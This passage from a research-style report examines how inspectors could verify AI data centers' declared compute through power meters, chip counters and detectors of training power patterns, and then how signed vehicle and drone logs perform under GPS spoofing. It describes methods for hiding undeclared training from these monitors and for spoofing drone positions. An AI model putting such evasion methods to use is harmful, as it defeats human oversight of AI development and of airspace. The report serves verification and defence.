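a day. At 10¹² operations per joule, that energy would pay for about 6.0 × 10²² operations. A meter that reads 10 percent low would hide about 100 chip-days of work every day, as much as 100 chips running around the clock.

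The verifier must also allow for repeated operations. Training software often calculates the same result twice because this can be quicker than fetching it from memory, so the chips perform more operations than the model needs. Banning repeats would simplify the comparison but slow down legitimate training.

The verifier counts a chip-hour as explained if the power draw or network traffic during that hour matches the pattern expected from the declared job. The verifier can learn the expected pattern by running the job on similar chips, or the prover can calculate it. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover might find a way to do the job in fewer chip-hours while preserving its pattern.

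### Hidden work that a power meter can miss

In the second method, uncertainty about η matters much more than a 10 percent meter error. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on how many bits each number has, on the chip's voltage, and on the numbers themselves, because a transistor uses more energy when it switches. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) found that replacing constant data with random data changed the power draw by up to 100 watts in tests of the H100 and H200.

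Kimpson and colleagues measured this range on an A100. The most energy-intensive operations used 19.5 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule) and the least energy-intensive used 0.786, a 25-fold difference. If the thousand 700-watt chips had the same range, the energy they use in a day could power between 3.1 × 10²¹ and 7.7 × 10²² operations.

Knowing what the prover declared narrows the range, but a prover can still exploit what is left. Suppose the declared work could plausibly cost anywhere from r₁ to r₂ per operation, and the prover runs it at the cheap end. The verifier has to accept an energy total based on r₂, so the prover can spend the difference on hidden work. The energy limit on hidden operations is

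[(r₂ − r₁)D + E]/r₃,

where E is the uncertainty in the energy that the chip uses for anything other than computing, and r₃ is the cost of a hidden operation. For declared work with 16-bit numbers, the A100 measurements gave r₁ = 1.10 and r₂ = 2.19 picojoules. Hidden work with 8-bit numbers could cost as little as 0.51. Each declared operation could therefore free enough energy for about two hidden ones.

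Hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. With both limits, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that a power meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's full capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100 percent because an A100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This worst case may be unreachable, since it assumes that every factor favors the prover as much as possible at the same time. In a test, the team matched the energy of an honest run while hiding work equal to 41 percent of capacity.

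A prover might also exploit ambiguous readings from several servers. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server's readings fit either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and a second server's readings fit either 200 of job A or 100 of job B. The prover could declare 100 operations of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, while actually running 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. To prevent this, the verifier could accept only declarations that assign each job to the server that does it efficiently.

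If the verifier re-runs the declared work and measures how much energy it uses, the limit on hidden work for an A100 falls from 116 to 34 percent of capacity. But the verifier must also know the clock speed of the prover's chip, because voltage changes with it, and no deployable method exists for checking that speed. Without the clock speed, the limit is still about 100 percent.

Kimpson and colleagues reached 5.9 percent by also assuming that the hidden work used at least as much energy as the parts of a real language model they measured, and that the chip was not in its coldest idle state. These figures come from one model of GPU, and nobody has worked out the limit for a whole data center. The researchers treated the chip's own energy counter as a trusted laboratory instrument, so an external meter would add its own uncertainty.

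The chip's activity counters give an honest operator a much better estimate. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) combines measurements of activity and clock speed to estimate how much of a GPU's capacity is in use. Taking a reading every 30 seconds for 50 minutes added less than 0.22 percentage points of error. A verifier could use these counters only if the prover couldn't falsify them.

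### Recognizing training by its power pattern

A verifier may want to know what kind of work a chip is doing as well as how much. Training repeats a cycle in which the chip processes data, calculates how the model's parameters should change, and updates them. The update is often limited by how fast memory can deliver data, so the chip briefly draws less power during this step.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded this pattern with a current probe on the supply cable of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other types of work. Software that learned from the recordings distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not learned from.

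The team then tried four ways to disguise training. The software detected three of them at least 99 percent of the time, although it had no earlier examples of the disguise being tested. It detected the fourth, which mixed small updates with ordinary use, between 48 and 88 percent of the time. Adding a test for the brief dip in power raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so even an undetected one would cause delays.

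This method works only if the verifier has examples of training to learn from. Also using one H200, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tested software that learned only what the declared work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had hidden in a day of recordings, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

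That false-alarm rate might still be too high for a large data center. If 1,000 GPUs each produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 2,700 a day. This estimate is very rough, because it is based on a single alarm, and the GPU was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours measured.

The approach also depends on the prover honestly recording the declared work. The software scores each five-second recording by how unusual it is, and Kimpson set the alarm level so that 5 percent of the permitted recordings would exceed it. If a prover trains a model during 5 percent of those recordings, the alarm level rises to the scores of the training. Adding 18 recordings of training to the 340 permitted ones made the software miss one type of hidden training completely, and no unusual alarms revealed the problem.

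Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and later run known examples of forbidden work to test the alarm. Recording on several days matters because software trained on a few minutes of one day's recordings flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days. An alarm shows only that the GPU did something undeclared, which might be a scientific calculation or an innocent mistake. The verifier would still have to investigate, as nuclear inspectors do when they find an anomaly.

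One power meter for the whole building would be more practical than a probe on every chip, which would be expensive. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the building's power demand rise and fall. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a detector that tracks this rhythm even if the rhythm's speed drifts. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

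The meter has to be fast enough. If it averages power over a time τ, a rhythm of f cycles a second shrinks to

|sin(πfτ)/(πfτ)|

of its original size. Averaging over half a second leaves 64 percent of a once-a-second rhythm, while averaging over a full second, as the H100's default reading does, removes it entirely. In the simulation, the meter needed at least two readings a second and an averaging time of no more than half a second.

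The best disguise the researchers found varied the amount of work in each cycle. It hid training in 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but the detector caught 87 percent of the disguised runs within a day. In a small training experiment, the disguise also required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result.

The researchers simulated all the power readings in this study and used their own model of ordinary AI use. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that innocent activity can produce a similar rhythm, including the processing of large batches of requests and the operation of circuits that manage a GPU's power.

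### When the prover owns the building

A power meter records only the electricity that passes through it, so the prover could bring in more through a second cable or run some chips from an unmetered generator. Strong magnetic or radio fields might disturb the meter, as they disturb tachographs and thermometers. A battery between the meter and the chips could smooth out the swings in power draw that training causes. Data centers may have such a battery for an innocent reason, since large swings in demand strain the power grid.

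Sealed enclosures are one way to protect meters from tampering. Baker and colleagues distinguish tamper-evident packaging, which shows inspectors that someone has opened it, from tamper-proof packaging, which prevents interference and is much harder to build. Cameras could monitor the meters between inspections. Inspectors would also look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and compare the metered total with the capacity of the electrical and cooling equipment.

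Heat measurements are useful here because they rely on a different physical principle. But the prover controls the cooling too, and could send some of the heat through pipes or air ducts that the verifier isn't measuring.

Where the meters are placed also matters. A few standard meters could cover a whole building, but their readings would include the power used by cooling, lighting and ordinary processors. Measuring each chip would remove this uncertainty, but might require thousands of meters and changes to the servers. If a battery smooths the demand, the verifier can place a meter between the battery and the chips, or measure the battery itself, because it has to charge and discharge in rhythm with the training it conceals.

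Meters can't show that the declared work took place. To check this, the verifier could rerun randomly chosen parts of the work and compare the results. The sample size matters, as it does when inspectors look for dummy chips. However, the prover could supply code or data designed to pass a partial check, so the verifier would need to examine those too. Rerunning also doesn't reveal work that the prover never declared, so the verifier still needs the meters to measure the total.

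Both sides would have to trust the computers that re-run the work, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The verifier needs to know that the computers give correct results, and the prover needs to know that they won't leak its models.

### What exists at the end of 2026

| Component | Stage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in power sensors | In use | The prover's software reads them |
| External power meters | In use for research | They need secure housings and vetting by both sides |
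| Recognizing work from a chip's current | Tests on one GPU | No tests on many GPUs or against a prover that adapts |
| Recognizing training from a building's power | Simulation | No measurements from a real data center |
| Re-running declared work | Proposal for inspections | It needs computers that both sides trust |
| Network taps | Proposal | Researchers have yet to show that a tap can verify a job |
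| Tamper-proof server enclosures | Proposal | Engineers still have to design suitable ones |

A network tap would copy the data passing between chips so that a trusted device could compare it with the declared job. This would give the verifier more detail than a power meter could. Scher and Thiergart also describe a secure processor that could sit next to an AI chip, save copies of the chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

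Governments could start inspections immediately. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and check that the chips stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspections can often make up for missing technology. They expect most of the technical methods to need years of development. They also doubt that power readings alone can reliably identify what a data center is doing if a government is trying to deceive the verifier.

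### Privacy and security costs

Accurate measurements can also expose the prover's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier studies that used unintended physical signals to recover the structure and parameters of AI models. Other studies reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a model were active. A probe that takes 10 million readings a second could therefore be used for spying. A building meter that takes two readings a second probably reveals much less about any one model, but it would still show how busy the prover is and when it trains. A network tap is a greater risk to secrets than either, because it handles the data itself.

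Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the records at the data center, where inspectors would read them under the owner's supervision. The owner could also take apart a random sample of the meters to look for hidden functions. Nuclear inspectors work under similar arrangements, and the host countries of seismic stations had the same concern.

Inspections and recordings would disrupt normal work. A company that serves many models would have to declare and record every type of job, then update the recordings when its software changed. Rules against repeating operations would make some training slower. The company would also have to let a rival's representatives near its most valuable equipment.

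Devices that can control or disable chips create further risks. One proposed enclosure would destroy the chip inside if it detected tampering, so a false alarm could destroy an expensive GPU. Someone who took control of a verification device that can disable chips could also shut down a data center. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

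## What signed logs from vehicles and drones can show

After a self-driving car crashes or a drone appears over an airport, investigators often have to rely on the machine's own log. They may want to know what the software received from its sensors, what it decided to do, and what was actually around the machine. If the sensors were spoofed, the log still accurately records the inputs and decisions, but it is a poor guide to what was around the machine.

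When researchers used a laser to make a false wall appear in front of a self-driving vehicle, the vehicle stopped. A complete signed log of that test would accurately show that the software received lidar points in the shape of a wall and decided to brake, but it would not be evidence of a real wall.

If a log contains every input and identifies the software version, investigators can check the recorded decisions by running that version on the same inputs and seeing whether it gives the same commands, allowing for small differences in timing. This doesn't show whether the inputs matched the vehicle's or drone's actual surroundings. To check that, investigators have to compare the log with other evidence.

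### Event recorders in automated cars

The logs that regulators require contain much less than this. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to cars that can steer and control their speed for long periods without the driver's help, at up to 130 kilometers per hour, on divided roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Each car must have a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), which makes an entry when the automated system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency maneuver or detects a collision, among other events. Each entry gives a code for the event, the reason for it, the date, and the time to within one second. Investigators must also be able to tell which software version the car was running.

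According to TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, the entries mainly help establish whether the driver or the system was in control, and whether the system followed the right procedure. They take up little space. A footnote to the regulation equates 2,500 timestamps with six months of use, or about 14 a day.

The data must survive a crash and remain readable if the car loses its main power supply. The regulation also requires "adequate protection against manipulation", such as a tamper-resistant design, but does not mention signatures. It does not require the DSSAD to store sensor data or the car's position. If a false wall made such a car brake hard, the record would show when the emergency maneuver began but not which readings caused it, even if the record were signed.

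Cars may also have an event data recorder, which stores technical data about a crash. The rules for these recorders, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, leave out the car's identity and location, information about the driver, and the date and time.

Newer rules require more data. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). UN guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, calls for data on the vehicle's motion and its sensors during events such as collisions. Two months before the vote, negotiators agreed to require images from 7 seconds before such an event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

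Camera images would help in some spoofing cases. If a laser hid a pedestrian from the lidar, an image would probably still show the pedestrian, and investigators could see that the sensors disagreed. An image would be less useful if the attacker had altered it before the car recorded it.

A seven-second recording may also be too short. A car traveling at 60 kilometers per hour covers 117 meters in that time, just enough to include the longest roadside lidar attack, which began from 110 meters away. But an attacker who uses false GPS signals may wait up to two minutes for a good moment to push a car out of its lane, so the start of the attack could fall outside the recording.

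The new requirements will not reach every car at once. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that countries still have to write the global technical regulation into their own rules, in whole or in part. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in January 2026 Sweden's representative asked whether the UN would also update the recorder requirements in Regulation No. 157.

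### Drone Remote ID

Drones in the United States and the EU must broadcast their identity and position through a system called Remote ID. *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power* (Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues, 2026) describes the technical standard, ASTM F3411, under which a drone sends its identity, position and velocity, and the position of its control station, over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi at least once a second. The drone's position comes from its own satellite navigation receiver, and nothing in the message proves that the transmitter is actually there.

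The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), the final US rule, dropped an early plan to require drones to report over a network as well as broadcast. A lasting record of a flight may therefore exist only if someone nearby received the broadcasts and saved them. Under the US operating rules in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, a pilot whose drone stops broadcasting must land it as soon as practicable. A drone that stops broadcasting, like a ship whose transponder goes silent, attracts attention sooner than one that broadcasts a plausible false position.

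US rules do not require drones to authenticate the Remote ID messages they broadcast. The ASTM standard describes an optional digital signature, but observers need an internet connection to check it, according to *TBRD* (Veara, Moy and colleagues, 2025). Without authentication, someone could record a registered drone's broadcasts and replay them near a stadium, making its pilot appear to be flying there illegally. A smuggler flying contraband into a prison could copy the identity of a legitimate drone.

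Two proposals would make such messages easier to authenticate. *DRIP Entity Tag Authentication Formats & Protocols for Broadcast Remote ID* (Wiethuechter et al., 2023) proposes signed messages that observers can check offline. Veara and colleagues' system uses delayed keys, as Galileo does, but the pilot's phone generates them and a trusted service stores the root key. In prototype tests, authenticating a message this way took 10 milliseconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for a digital signature, which is too slow for a drone to sign a new message every second.

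Veara and colleagues also simulated four drones that used one another's broadcasts to avoid collisions. False, replayed and relayed messages could disrupt their flight, and authentication reduced the problem. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) warns of the same danger for small drones that can't detect nearby aircraft with their own sensors.

Neither proposal can show that a reported position is true. The ASTM standard defines authentication as verifying who originated a message, and Veara and colleagues exclude GPS spoofing from their threat model. Their system also assumes that drones and observers set their clocks by satellite navigation, so false signals that set an observer's clock back might make old keys usable again, as happened with Galileo's authentication.

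### Checking a broadcast by its strength

Dickerson and colleagues tried to verify a drone's position from the strength of its broadcast at several receivers on the ground. In decibels, the strength at a receiver is

r = β − 10γ log₁₀ d + w,

where d is the distance to the drone, β depends mainly on the transmitter's power, γ describes how quickly the signal weakens with distance, and w is random variation. In open air γ is about 2, so a receiver 400 meters from the drone should get a signal about 6 decibels weaker than one 200 meters away. If the drone reports a position at equal distances from both receivers, this difference is suspicious.

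Remote ID messages don't include the transmitter's power, so the verifier has to estimate β and γ from the same measurements. If a drone reports a position very far away, its supposed distances to all the receivers are almost equal. Adjusting β can account for their shared component, and adjusting γ can account for part of the remaining differences. In some directions, a false position can therefore stay undetected no matter how far it is from the true one.

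This limit applies only to tests that accept any value of γ. The value needed to explain a distant false position grows roughly in proportion to the distance, so a verifier could reject physically implausible values. Receiving a Bluetooth message from a drone supposedly 50 kilometers away would also strongly suggest that the position is false. Smaller falsifications near the receivers are harder to rule out this way. Dickerson and colleagues tested their method only in simulation, and they assumed that the drone transmits at constant power.

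### A drone that signs a false position

Suppose a drone is set to hover over a field, 400 meters west of a restricted zone. An attacker takes over its GPS receiver and shifts the calculated position west by 1 meter per second. The autopilot keeps correcting by flying east. After ten minutes the drone is 200 meters inside the zone, but its signed log still places it over the field. The log correctly records the positions that the autopilot received and the commands it gave.

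Accelerometer data could reveal a sudden change in the calculated position, but probably not this slow one. A constant accelerometer error of 0.001 g grows, by the formula ½at², to a position error of about 1,800 meters in ten minutes, three times the distance the drone actually moved. If the attacker had shifted the calculated position by 600 meters in ten seconds, the same sensor error would have added only half a meter, and the log would show a large movement without the acceleration needed to produce it. In the slow attack, the drone's slight tilt to the east would look like a response to a light breeze.

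Air pressure falls by about 12 pascals for each meter of height near sea level, so a barometer could expose a false GPS height. It can't detect sideways movement over flat ground. The log should contain the barometer's own readings, because false GPS speeds can distort a height estimate that combines the barometer with other sensors, as the test at White Sands showed.

The receiver's raw measurements for each satellite could reveal a sudden rise in signal strength or an unexplained change in the receiver's clock. A short recording of the radio signal itself would be better evidence, because investigators could search it for weaker copies of the genuine signals and, once Galileo's encrypted service is operational, for the encrypted code. A careful attacker might leave few traces even in these records, but a log that contains only the calculated position gives investigators no radio data to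 examine.

**Ground radar.** A radar that tracked the drone would show it 600 meters east of its logged position. This is the strongest evidence of the four because the attacker's signals don't affect the radar. But the radar might miss a small drone or confuse it with another drone.

The drone has to save its inertial, barometer and radio measurements during the flight because nobody can re-create them later. It should also sign them separately from the combined position, or the operator could invent matching values afterward. Radar data would come from someone else, so the log doesn't have to include them. But investigators need accurate times to match a radar track to the drone, and the drone's clock may depend on the same receiver that was spoofed.

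### Liability and self-spoofing

A log showing that the autopilot responded correctly to false positions can rule out a software malfunction, but it doesn't necessarily clear the manufacturer. Under Regulation No. 157, cyberattacks must not impair an automated car's system, and a single perception malfunction should not lead to a hazardous event. An injured person could argue that the car should not have relied on one sensor that an outsider could spoof. The UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that recorder data could help settle liability questions, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group did not consider this the main purpose.

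The log also doesn't identify the attacker. A counterfeit satellite signal contains no reliable information about its sender, who may be the drone's own operator.

An operator might spoof a drone's receiver to create an alibi. The drone could film a restricted site while its signed log and Remote ID broadcasts placed it over a field. In this case the operator would want to hide the spoofing, but raw radio measurements could expose it.

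An operator could also fly into the zone on purpose and transmit crude counterfeit signals to create an excuse. Raw measurements would then support the operator's story, because they would prove that the receiver had been exposed to false signals.

As at sea, false positions from many receivers at once suggest an outside transmitter. If only one drone was affected, the attacker could have been its operator or an outsider targeting only that drone. Investigators would have to look beyond the log, for example at the drone's hardware and at who gained from the flight. If courts excused every operator whose log contained counterfeit signals, operators would have a reason to transmit such signals to their own drones.

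### How much raw data to keep

Raw data are useful but take up space. A receiver that records 5 million radio samples a second, at 2 bytes each, fills 36 gigabytes an hour. Saving a fiftieth of a second of samples every 30 seconds would take 24 megabytes an hour. These snippets could miss a brief attack, but a ten-minute takeover would span about 20 of them.

CLEPA, the European car suppliers' association, objects to broad recording requirements, warning in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that storing excessive data would raise cloud storage costs and complicate vehicle designs. This is a strong argument against keeping every sensor's raw output permanently, but a weaker one against short recordings around a crash, which the vehicle can store itself.

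Privacy rules can make spoofing harder to investigate. Regulation No. 157 allows countries to require the removal of dates and times when investigators retrieve DSSAD entries together with crash data. Without the time and place of a crash, nobody can check whether other vehicles nearby reported interference. Images and locations are sensitive because they can show who was in the street and where a driver went.

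Researchers have proposed signed records to protect the privacy of people on the ground. In *Privaros* (2020), a delivery drone signs a list of the programs it ran, so that a landowner can check that the required privacy software was running. *Privadome* (2022) describes drones that send a signed audit trail to people who ask for one. These records describe the drone's software, not its surroundings. If a drone applied different privacy rules in different places, a false position could make it apply the wrong rules and still produce a valid record.

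A drone could limit the loss of privacy by keeping raw recordings in its own storage and putting only a hash of each one in the signed log. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the recording, but investigators who later obtained the recording could check that nobody had changed it. The operator could still delete an incriminating recording, so regulators would need a rule for missing ones, such as rejecting spoofing as an excuse unless the operator produces the recording.
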